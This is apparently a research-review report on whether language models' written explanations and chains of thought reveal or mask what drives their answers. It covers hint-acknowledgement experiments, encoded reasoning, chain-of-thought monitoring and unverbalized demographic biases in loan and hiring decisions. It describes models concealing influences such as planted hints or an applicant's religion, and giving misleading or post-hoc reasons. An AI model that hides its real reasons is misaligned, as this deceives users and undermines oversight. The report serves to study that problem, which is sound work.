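# How a language model's explanations can reveal or mask what drives its predictions

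## What it means for an explanation to reveal or mask a signal

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each new token depending on all the text before it. A user can ask the model a question and get both an answer and an explanation, which is text that gives reasons for the answer. People use these explanations to check a diagnosis, trace an error to its source, or look for bias in a decision. This works only if the stated reasons influenced the answer, which is not always the case. The explanation may give a sensible reason that played no part, while omitting something else in the input that did influence the answer.

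In this report, the signal is whatever actually influences the model's answer. An explanation reveals the signal when it names it, and masks the signal when it leaves the reader thinking that something else led to the answer. Because masking is defined by its effect on the reader, it can happen without the model intending it.

Researchers often assume that a model's explanation reveals what drives its predictions. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,000 papers on chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. By their count, 21.7% of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that this text accurately describes the model's computation, as did 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. GPT-4o classified the papers, so the percentages are approximate.

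### A film review, and two orders of answering

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The label should depend on the reviewer's tone, but words that don't express tone can also be more common in positive reviews. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple word-count classifier to sentences from film reviews and found that "spielberg" had become strong evidence for the positive label, along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The name expresses no opinion, but Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so a classifier that relies on the name will usually be right on ordinary data. It goes wrong on the minority of reviews where the name and tone don't match, such as a harsh review of a Spielberg film.

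A language model can explain its label after writing it, which is called predict-then-explain, or before writing it, which is called explain-then-predict and is what a chain of thought does. *e-SNLI* (2018), which collected human-written explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, tried both orders. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) writes predict-then-explain as $y \oplus \varepsilon$ and explain-then-predict as $\varepsilon \oplus y$, where $y$ is the answer, $\varepsilon$ is the explanation and $\oplus$ joins them in that order.

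The order matters because a token can depend only on the tokens before it. An explanation can therefore help produce the label only if it comes first, and coming first doesn't prove that it helped. The network's processing of the review may in effect have already determined the label "positive". The explanation that follows is then post-hoc, meaning that it justifies an answer already settled, even though it appears before the label.

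### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what influenced the prediction, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. "The reviewer is enthusiastic" is a plausible explanation for almost any positive label on a review. Whether it is faithful depends on what influenced the model's prediction, which a reader can't determine from the explanation alone.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) emphasized the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility because papers kept conflating them. They argued against asking people to rate faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Comparing explanations with the correct answers doesn't measure faithfulness either, because an explanation can accurately show why a model misclassified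 a review.

An explanation can also help readers make better decisions without revealing what drove the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the outputs whose highlights look sensible and distrust the rest, so their decisions improve even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system produced its output.

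Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful. An explanation simplifies the computation, so it loses information and will fail to match the computation on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. A method might do well on film reviews but badly on question answering.

Training tends to favour plausible explanations. Models often learn to explain through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and those examples usually contain reasons that people wrote. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback could work against faithful explanations. This is a conjecture, but a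 simple argument supports it. Human raters see the text and not the computation, so a convincing false reason can score as well as a true one.

### Does the text report the cause, and does the answer depend on the text?

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend causally on the text of the explanation, which is possible only if the explanation comes before the prediction.

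The film reviews show that whether an explanation reports the cause of a label is separate from whether the label depends on the explanation. Suppose the model writes "positive" and then "because this is a Spielberg film", and the name did drive the label. The explanation reports the cause, but the label doesn't depend on the explanation because the model wrote the label first. Now suppose the name leads the model to write "the tone is warm", and the model then bases its label on that sentence. Editing the sentence changes the label, so the label does depend on the explanation, but the explanation doesn't mention the director.

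Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the properties separately. First, capable models can solve many tasks without writing anything down, so it may be hard to make them rely on the text. Second, even a model that relies on the text could use words differently from how people do, either because their meanings gradually drifted or because some pressure in training favoured a hidden code.

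Papers in this field use terms differently. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures "causal concept faithfulness", which compares a concept's effect on the answer with the effect that the explanation implies. This is explanatory faithfulness in the terms above. Barez and colleagues combine everything into one notion with four conditions: the reasoning steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound by ordinary standards. The soundness condition fits poorly with the others, because a model that reasons badly and reports its bad reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but go on to describe the four conditions as jointly necessary.

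### Four ways to connect signal, text and answer

A model can produce the same label and the same explanation through quite different processes. Most of the processes that the experiments try to distinguish fall into four types.

**The answer is computed through the text.**

> review → explanation → label

The model writes "the reviewer is bored" and predicts "negative" from that sentence. *CASE* (2026), a method for training models to base their answers on their explanations in this way, gives three criteria. The explanation must predict the answer, the answer must vary with the explanation when the instruction stays the same, and the instruction must have no further effect on the answer once the explanation is fixed.

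Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and the instruction separately. On school maths problems, putting random digits into GPT-3.5-turbo's reasoning cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while rewording the instruction and keeping the reasoning left accuracy at 74.2%, so the answers depended on the reasoning. On sums with long numbers, corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, which was not a significant change, but rewording the instruction lowered it to 53.2%. The model is long out of date, but the comparison still shows that how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning can change from one task to the next.

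Passing this test doesn't show what shaped the text. If Spielberg's name led the model to write "the tone is warm", and the model then based its label on those words, the text masked the name's influence.

**Answer and text come from the same internal state.**

> label ← internal state → explanation

In this case, the model's internal state encodes a conclusion, and both the prediction and the explanation depend on it. Deleting the explanation wouldn't change the prediction. The explanation could still be accurate, for example if the internal state encodes "Spielberg film, hence favourable" and the explanation names Spielberg. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes such text as an explanation of a hidden belief rather than as reasoning.

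Researchers disagree about whether models have this sort of access to their own states. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model could learn to explain its own internals better than other models could, including more capable ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained each of two small models to predict behaviour, using data about itself and data about the other, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found the advantage in one pair of models but not consistently elsewhere.

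**The answer comes from the signal, and the text from a learned idea of a good reason.**

> director → label
>
> learned idea of a good reason → explanation

Barez and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found features that work like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. It most likely learned that description from the many worked sums in its training text. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that if people and models solve a task differently, a model that imitates human explanations may give no insight into its own process.

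Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, write the predict-then-explain case as

$$Y = f_\theta(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = g_\theta(X, Y, U_Z)$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ the decision, $Z$ the explanation, $\theta$ the model's parameters and each $U$ a set of factors that nobody observes, such as habits from training. $Y$ appears among the inputs to $Z$. An explanation can therefore fit its label perfectly just because the model had the label in front of it and found something in the review to go with it.

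A stock reason can also be true by luck. If tone did drive the label for this review, a model that cites tone every time is right about it. Bao and colleagues' tests can't distinguish this arrangement from the shared internal state, because the explanation's text doesn't influence the answer in either.

**The text carries the answer in a form the reader does not recognise.**

> director → wording of the explanation → label

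The model could open its explanation with "The reviewer" when the review names Spielberg and "This review" when it doesn't, discuss tone in both cases, and then choose its label based on the opening words. Every test of whether the label depends on the explanation's text would come out positive, even though the meaning a reader takes from that text plays no part in choosing the label. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "encoded reasoning" for progress towards an answer that relies on conventions beyond normal meaning, such as codebooks or rules about position.

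Explanations can also give away a label harmlessly in ordinary data. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the human explanations in e-SNLI mostly do this by their form. For example, one that begins "There cannot be..." goes with a contradiction, whatever the sentences are about. Coded explanations need not look odd, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) rejects the idea that "Trojan explanations" are implausible by default.

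Real models can mix these arrangements. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work that found models solving a problem by a shortcut while also following the written steps, with the two pathways meeting in later layers. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) keeps only examples where the text clearly matters, but acknowledges that the model may still use reasoning it never writes down.

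### Cross-wiring the reviews

The simplest way to find a signal is to make a counterfactual edit, which changes only one part of the input to see whether the prediction changes. Cheah and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked for the motive, a model might choose "to be helpful". If the story instead says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might switch to "to take credit". Nothing else changed, so the added word caused the switch. An explanation of the new answer reveals this influence if it mentions the secrecy, and masks it if it instead repeats how generous Jordan is. In the film case, we would delete Spielberg's name and record whether the label changes (influence) and whether the explanation cites the name (mention).

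Researchers can use edits to test what a model has already learned. They can also choose in advance what it will learn by training it on cross-wired data, in which they deliberately mismatch signals that normally agree. This differs from counterfactually augmented data, as in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), where people made minimal changes to film reviews to flip the correct label.

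"Cross-wired" is this report's own descriptive term. Papers call such data shuffled, mismatched or cross-model, and they don't all scramble the same thing. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, shuffled explanations among training examples so that none explained its own input. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) put swapped explanations, or explanations from mismatched datasets, into the prompt and did not change the model's training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* uses "cross-model" to mean that one model explains another's behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) regenerates the explanations during training so that a chosen fraction disagrees with what the model currently does.

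To apply this recipe to the film reviews, a researcher would collect favorable and unfavorable reviews, some naming Spielberg and some not, including many in which the name and the tone point to different labels. The researcher would label each review by the name alone, positive if Spielberg appears and negative if he doesn't, and add an explanation citing whatever tone would justify the label. For example, a scathing review of a Spielberg film would be labeled "positive", with an explanation that cites the reviewer's enthusiasm. The researcher would then fine-tune a model on these examples and give it new reviews in which name and tone conflict.

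Take one of those, a scathing review of a Spielberg film. The model can produce six combinations.

| Label | Explanation cites | What this would show | What it would leave undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | an enthusiastic tone | The label goes with the director. The explanation masks this and misdescribes the review. | Whether the text is a stock reason, or (if it came first) carried the label |
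| Positive | the director | The explanation names the signal, though no training explanation did. | Whether this comes from the model's own state or from general knowledge that Spielberg's films win praise |
| Positive | a scathing tone | Label and text visibly disagree, so the label doesn't follow from what the text means. | Whether the wording carried the label in some other way |
| Negative | a scathing tone | The label goes with tone, so the cross-wiring didn't take hold on this review. | Whether the explanation is faithful, or cites tone from habit |
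| Negative | the director | The label goes with tone while the explanation points elsewhere. | Whether the name also pulled on the label and lost |
| Negative | an enthusiastic tone | The text contradicts both the review and the label. | Whether the name shaped the text alone, or the model simply erred |

"Goes with" is deliberately weak. One label on one review could have many causes, so each row needs a counterfactual edit to support it. If replacing Spielberg's name with an unknown director's changes the label from "positive" to "negative", the name influenced the label. If the label stays the same after that edit but changes when someone rewrites the review in a different tone, the tone influenced it.

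The training rewarded exactly this pairing of an enthusiastic explanation with a positive label. The pairing would therefore prove that a model can decide on one feature and cite another, but it wouldn't show how often models do this when nobody has arranged it. Similarly, if the training explanations had named the director, the model would name the director and be right, even if its explanations had no link to its computation. The most informative row is probably the one where the model names Spielberg although every explanation in its training was about tone.

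Telling the four arrangements apart takes further interventions. With explain-then-predict, a researcher can keep the review fixed and change the explanation. If the label changes too, it depends on the explanation. If the label also changes when the explanation is reworded without changing its meaning, the wording probably encodes information beyond that meaning. Distinguishing a shared internal state from a stock reason requires examining the activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes a text. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) separates the pass in which a model decides from the pass in which it explains, and studies the explanation with the answer held fixed. In the film review example, a researcher would keep the answer "positive", alter the activations that carry the director's name, and check whether the explanation changes. If it still cites tone,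 it comes from something other than those activations.

Researchers disagree about how much outside tests can establish on their own. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests that use only a model's outputs measure whether those outputs are consistent with one another, which falls short of measuring faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues (2024) reply that when an edit shifts the model's output, it does show that the model's decision process depends on the edited words in that context. That seems right, but it doesn't show where the explanation came from. Siegel and colleagues add that looking inside the model is no guarantee either. One method was claimed to detect from a model's activations when the model "knows" its answer is untrue, but later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

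## Hints that change the answer and go unmentioned

The simplest way to test whether an explanation leaves out an influence on the model's answer is to add one deliberately. An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a suggested answer or some other bias added. Among the cases where the model switches to the suggested option, the experimenter counts how many explanations acknowledge the suggestion.

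### One question from prompt to verdict

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Anyone can download these models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The 498 four-option questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

An invented question illustrates Young's procedure. Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon: (A) methane, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide or (D) argon? In the baseline run, the model sees only the question and correctly picks nitrogen. The experimenter then chooses one of the three wrong options at random, say methane, and adds to the prompt that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is A. The model now writes that methane fills Titan's lakes and forms its clouds, so it must also make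 up most of the air, and then picks A.

This counts as influence because the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one. If the model had stayed with nitrogen or moved to argon, Young would have left the run out. Another language model then acts as judge and reads the reasoning. It finds lakes and clouds but no professor, so its verdict is that the model didn't acknowledge the hint. Over many questions,

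$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

The acknowledgement rate is calculated only from cases where the model switches its answer after seeing a hint, so it doesn't measure how often the model follows hints. A model that almost never follows them can still have a low acknowledgement rate.

### Acknowledgement rates since 2023

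Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts, they gave models prompts that contained worked examples and a bias, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, these biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

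Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint and questions from MMLU and GPQA. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes modestly increased acknowledgement, but the gains then levelled off. Where such training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

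Young used the same six types of hint but worded them differently. His overall rate was 69.7%, with models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two flagship models from around the start of 2026, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, scored 73.1% and 68.3%. Size explained little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

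There is less evidence on closed models, partly because their developers often show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of the model's subsequent behaviour. A model could fit that description without ever mentioning a hint, because reasoning that supports "methane" matches the answer "methane" even when a hint prompted both.

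All these rates are for the reasoning, which many users never open. Young also searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young thinks the gap suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. Keyword counts can't establish that, because a brief answer omits most of the reasoning, and a search for "professor" also counts texts in which the model disagrees with the professor. Still, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

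### Which switches count, and which mentions

Some switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint. A model that gives two options similar probabilities may answer differently on a second run, and if it picks the hinted option by chance, its explanation correctly omits the hint. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that chance switches spread evenly over the available options.

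Suppose that 30% of runs on four-option questions switch to the hinted option, while 6% switch to one of the two remaining options. That is 3% for each of those two, so about 3% should reach the hinted option by chance as well. The hint gets credit for the other 27 of the 30 points. With $n$ options, a share $p$ of runs that switch to the hinted option and a share $q$ that switch elsewhere, the proportion of switches due to the hint is

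$$1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

which is 0.9 here. Dividing the raw acknowledgement rate by this proportion gives the corrected rate, so a raw 36% becomes 40%.

The assumption of an even spread fails when the hint points to the correct answer, because a model that got the question wrong once may well get it right on a second try. The correction would then attribute too many switches to the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raises this concern in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) and addresses it by keeping only questions that a model gets wrong in ten out of ten attempts. Young's hints always point to a wrong option, which also helps, but his rates don't subtract chance switches.

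The definition of an acknowledgement makes an even bigger difference. Young scored the same 10,276 switches in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three models.

| What the hint tells the model | Switches | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
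| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

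The sixth type moves the target option to position A and adds no text. It produced only 186 switches, and Young left it out of this comparison.

With the professor hint, the rate ranges from about half to nearly all, depending on the method. The Titan example suggests why. A model might write that the professor favours methane, say it will work the problem out itself, and then give the argument about lakes and clouds. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge who checks whether the answer depended on the hint may not. A reader could easily conclude that the model chose its answer because of the lakes.

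Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more lenient judge. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge. It is safer to compare hints or models within one study. In his, Young finds that models least often acknowledge hints based on an earlier answer or an expert's opinion, and most often acknowledge hints that involve breaking rules.

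Models may also be more likely to mention a hint when it is harmful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. One possible reason is that a correct hint leads to an answer the model can justify from the puzzle alone, without mentioning the hint.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

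If the hint caused the switch to methane and the model wrote only about lakes, then by definition the explanation masked the signal. The written reasoning may still have affected the answer, and a model that leaves out a hint may still mention other things that influence it.

The experiment also answers a narrower question than people often think. It tests whether the model uses information that isn't in its reasoning text when it produces its answer. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that nobody knows enough about a model's internals to compare that text with the actual process.

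In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object more directly to calling an explanation unfaithful because it doesn't acknowledge a hint. They ran the hint experiment on three small models and found, as others had, that the explanations failed to acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then asked whether the hint in those cases changed the answer directly or by changing the reasoning.

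To separate the two routes, they combined questions and reasoning from different runs. Let $x$ be the plain question and $c$ the reasoning that the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the hinted question and the reasoning that goes with that. If $p_h$ is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

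$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. For the indirect effect, the model in the Titan example would see the question without the professor, followed by the paragraph about lakes and clouds. If methane becomes more probable, the paragraph itself pushes the model towards methane.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. So reasoning that never mentions the hint can still carry part of its influence, and isn't always a justification for an answer the model had already settled on. How the reasoning carries that influence is less clear. *Thought Branches* (2025) contrasts two ways this could happen. The reasoning could be plainly illogical, so that the same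 model would reject it if it hadn't seen the hint, or a slight bias could build up from sentence to sentence, mostly unseen. Restarting the model from different points in its reasoning can help tell these apart.

This result shows that the reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't make the reasoning any more informative about the hint. The same is true of the earlier example with Spielberg's name and "the tone is warm." The masking may even be harder to catch, because a reader who edits the paragraph about lakes will see the answer change and may take that as proof that the lakes were the real reason.

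Zaman and Srivastava prefer to call such explanations incomplete, and argue that a model that omits a hint once may mention it on another attempt. They sampled 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one in $k$ would acknowledge the hint. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% at $k = 16$ for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. When the hint was attached data or black squares beside the suggested option, drawing more samples barely raised it.

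A rising curve is weak evidence for incompleteness. If a model acknowledges a hint at random in 10% of its explanations, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 explanations is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random acknowledgement should produce similar growth for every type of hint. But if the rate for attached data were 0.1%, the same formula would give under 2%, and the curve would look flat. Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so lack of space is an unlikely explanation for the omissions. Still, someone who can draw many explanations from the model has a better chance of learning about the professor than someone who reads one.

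Their judge was poor at spotting acknowledgements of the hint. Only 36% of the texts it flagged contained one, and it found only 31% of the texts that did, so some reasoning counted as silent had acknowledged the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also ran two tests of whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They repeated these on texts that contained no hint words, and their findings held.

### Hints that need working out

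A model can use a hint that a professor favors answer "A" without writing anything down, because it can pick up the "A" in a single pass through the network. The hint's absence from the written reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that influences that take several steps to work out would also be missing. A model that has to plan or calculate may need the written reasoning as working space, and then the steps should appear there.

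METR tested this with 131 clues. For each one, the researchers asked a model to solve the clue without written reasoning and estimated the probability it gave to the right solution. They called a clue trivial if this probability was at least 99%, and said it required reasoning if it was 1% or less. The clues they reused from Anthropic's earlier tests, including the one with the professor, were trivial for every model. A harder clue, placed in a note about a code change, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

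METR then gave the models maths problems that they had always failed, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were integers that a model is unlikely to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its reasoning steps nor mentioned the clue.

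That result strongly supports the reply, but only on a lenient standard. A model passes if it writes out the main steps, even if it gives a false account of where they came from. METR gives the example of a model that calculates $7 + 8 \times 2$ from a clue and attributes the numbers to a dream. When METR checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

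METR also used a special prompt, which it calls rather unnatural, to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt could have made the models more open about the clues too. METR tried to check this with prompts designed to make models obscure their reasoning, and reports that modest efforts didn't change the results.

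METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problem, the model's reasoning and its answer, without telling it about the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well with trivial clues, which the models often left unmentioned. So an explanation can leave out a clue and still show that the stated reasons weren't enough to reach the answer. This probably works best in maths, where an answer that appears without the necessary steps stands out.

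### Influences that nobody planted

These experiments share a limitation. The researchers know the one cue that matters and have decided in advance to look for one behaviour, giving the hinted answer. Someone who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application doesn't know beforehand which cues to check.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, also use yes-or-no decisions, but search for the cues. They gave seven models job, loan and university applications. Their automated pipeline sorts the applications for a task into groups and shows a language model 30 examples, without the decisions. The model proposes features that might sway a decision and writes instructions for adding and removing each one, which the pipeline uses to make two versions of an application. Another model discards features whose edits also change something else, which removed 42%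 of the candidates.

The pipeline next finds applications where the decision flips between the two versions. If the feature has no effect, flips should go in each direction equally often, and a statistical test checks whether they do. The significance threshold gets stricter as the number of features grows, because some would otherwise pass by chance. The pipeline then drops any feature that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped cases. Arcuschin and colleagues call each significant feature that remains an "unverbalized bias", using "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

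In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured female candidates and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people, without mentioning gender or race. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 percentage points, although the job description didn't ask for any language. In the loan task, Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.8 points more often when they indicated good English and 4.4 points more often when their tone was formal.

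In the clearest example of masking, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion, but cited religion in just 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only in the sentence about religion, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

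Some of the decisions behind that percentage would have flipped by chance, because the model gave only one response per version, and in those cases there was no influence of religion to report. The effect size and significance level imply roughly 350 flips among 2,500 applications, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. The imbalance is good evidence that religion shifted decisions overall, but it doesn't identify which of the 220 flips religion caused, so a single pair like the one above can only illustrate the pattern.

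About a third of the detected biases are less certain because their 95% confidence intervals include zero. Edits can also introduce unintended differences, and the pipeline can't find a feature that nobody proposes. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow a secret bias and keep it out of its reasoning, the pipeline missed 15% of the cases.

METR's reassuring result doesn't extend to influences such as an applicant's religion or tone. A model can detect these without writing out any steps, so they are more like the professor's opinion than the Latin phrase. A reader also can't rely on a missing calculation to reveal them, because the same finances can support a plausible case for approving or rejecting the loan.

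The pipeline misses one important kind of masking, in which a model mentions a feature but falsely denies that it mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues count a feature as verbalized even if the model dismisses it as "not a factor". Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up demographic details, in one case calling them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail had changed the decision, the explanation would have misled the reader, but the pipeline would still have counted the detail as verbalized.

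## Inserted words and the correlation between influence and mention

The acknowledgement rates in the hint experiments count only hints that changed the answer. A model that mentioned every hint would therefore score 100%, even though readers couldn't use its explanations to tell which hints mattered. To test whether a mention is evidence of influence, experimenters also need edits that don't change the prediction. Inserting random words into a sentence produces many of these, along with some that do change it.

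### The counterfactual test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the inserted-word test. One of its datasets was e-SNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model chose "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the second sentence became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction" and explained, "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the prediction.

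In symbols, let $x'$ be the input $x$ with the words $W$ inserted, $\hat y$ the model's prediction and $\hat e$ the words of its explanation. The explanation of the new prediction is unfaithful if

$$\hat y(x') \neq \hat y(x) \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap \hat e(x') = \varnothing$$

The inserted words came from two sources. The first was a dictionary, from which Atanasova and colleagues randomly drew an adjective to place before a noun or an adverb before a verb. The second was the editor, a separate model trained to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label. They used it to generate words that fit a label other than the one predicted by the model under test. Each source supplied four candidates at each of four positions.

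They tested T5-base, a small language model, after fine-tuning it on human-written explanations. The highest failure rate was on a dataset of commonsense questions, at 59% of all questions. At least one insertion changed the model's answer to 67% of the questions, and in 88% of those cases the explanation omitted an insertion that had changed it. The highest failure rates on the other two datasets were 37% for e-SNLI and 52% for ComVE, where the model has to pick which of two sentences violates common sense.

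These percentages depend on how many insertions the experimenters try. A question counts as a failure if any insertion influences the prediction and the explanation doesn't mention it, so trying more words would probably turn up more failures. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading their figures as an overall rate of unfaithful explanations, and point out that a model could pass the test every time and still give unfaithful explanations.

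### How a model can pass by mentioning everything

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues found that a model can easily pass the test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, which then always includes the inserted word. Such an explanation is useless because it doesn't separate the words that affected the prediction from the rest.

The test misses this because it ignores insertions that left the prediction unchanged. Suppose that an experimenter makes 100 insertions and records both influence and mention, with these invented results:

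| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction changes | 20 | 20 |
| Prediction stays the same | 10 | 50 |

Real examples of all four outcomes are easy to find. Siegel and colleagues tested Meta's 2023 model Llama-2 70B on a sentence about people in a carriage pulled by four horses, paired with "The horses are scrawny." Inserting "joyous" before "horses" changed the prediction from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the model explained that the horses are joyous and therefore not scrawny. This example belongs in the top left cell, and the blue suit example belongs in the top right.

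In the bottom-left example, the input paired a description of a child holding up a white dress with "a dog badly eats his food". The word "badly" barely changed the model's probabilities, but the explanation mentioned it. In the bottom-right example, calling a father and son in a field of flowers "corrupt" had little effect on the model's prediction about whether people were picking flowers, and the explanation did not mention the word.

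The counterfactual test uses only the top row, where the explanations mention 20 of the 40 influential words, or 50%. A model that mentioned all 100 words would score 100%.

A related score can be high just because predictions rarely change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to models that take images as input. It describes a score equal to 1 minus the fraction of all edits that changed the prediction but were not mentioned in the explanation. For the table above, the score would be $1 - 20/100$, or 80%. If only four edits in 100 changed the prediction and the explanations mentioned none of them, the score would be 96%. The paper therefore also gives the mention rate among changed predictions alone, which would be zero in that case.

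### Two correlations

Siegel and colleagues instead measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. They also replace the yes-or-no measure of influence, because it depends on which label is most probable. A word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the prediction, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, even though its effect is much larger.

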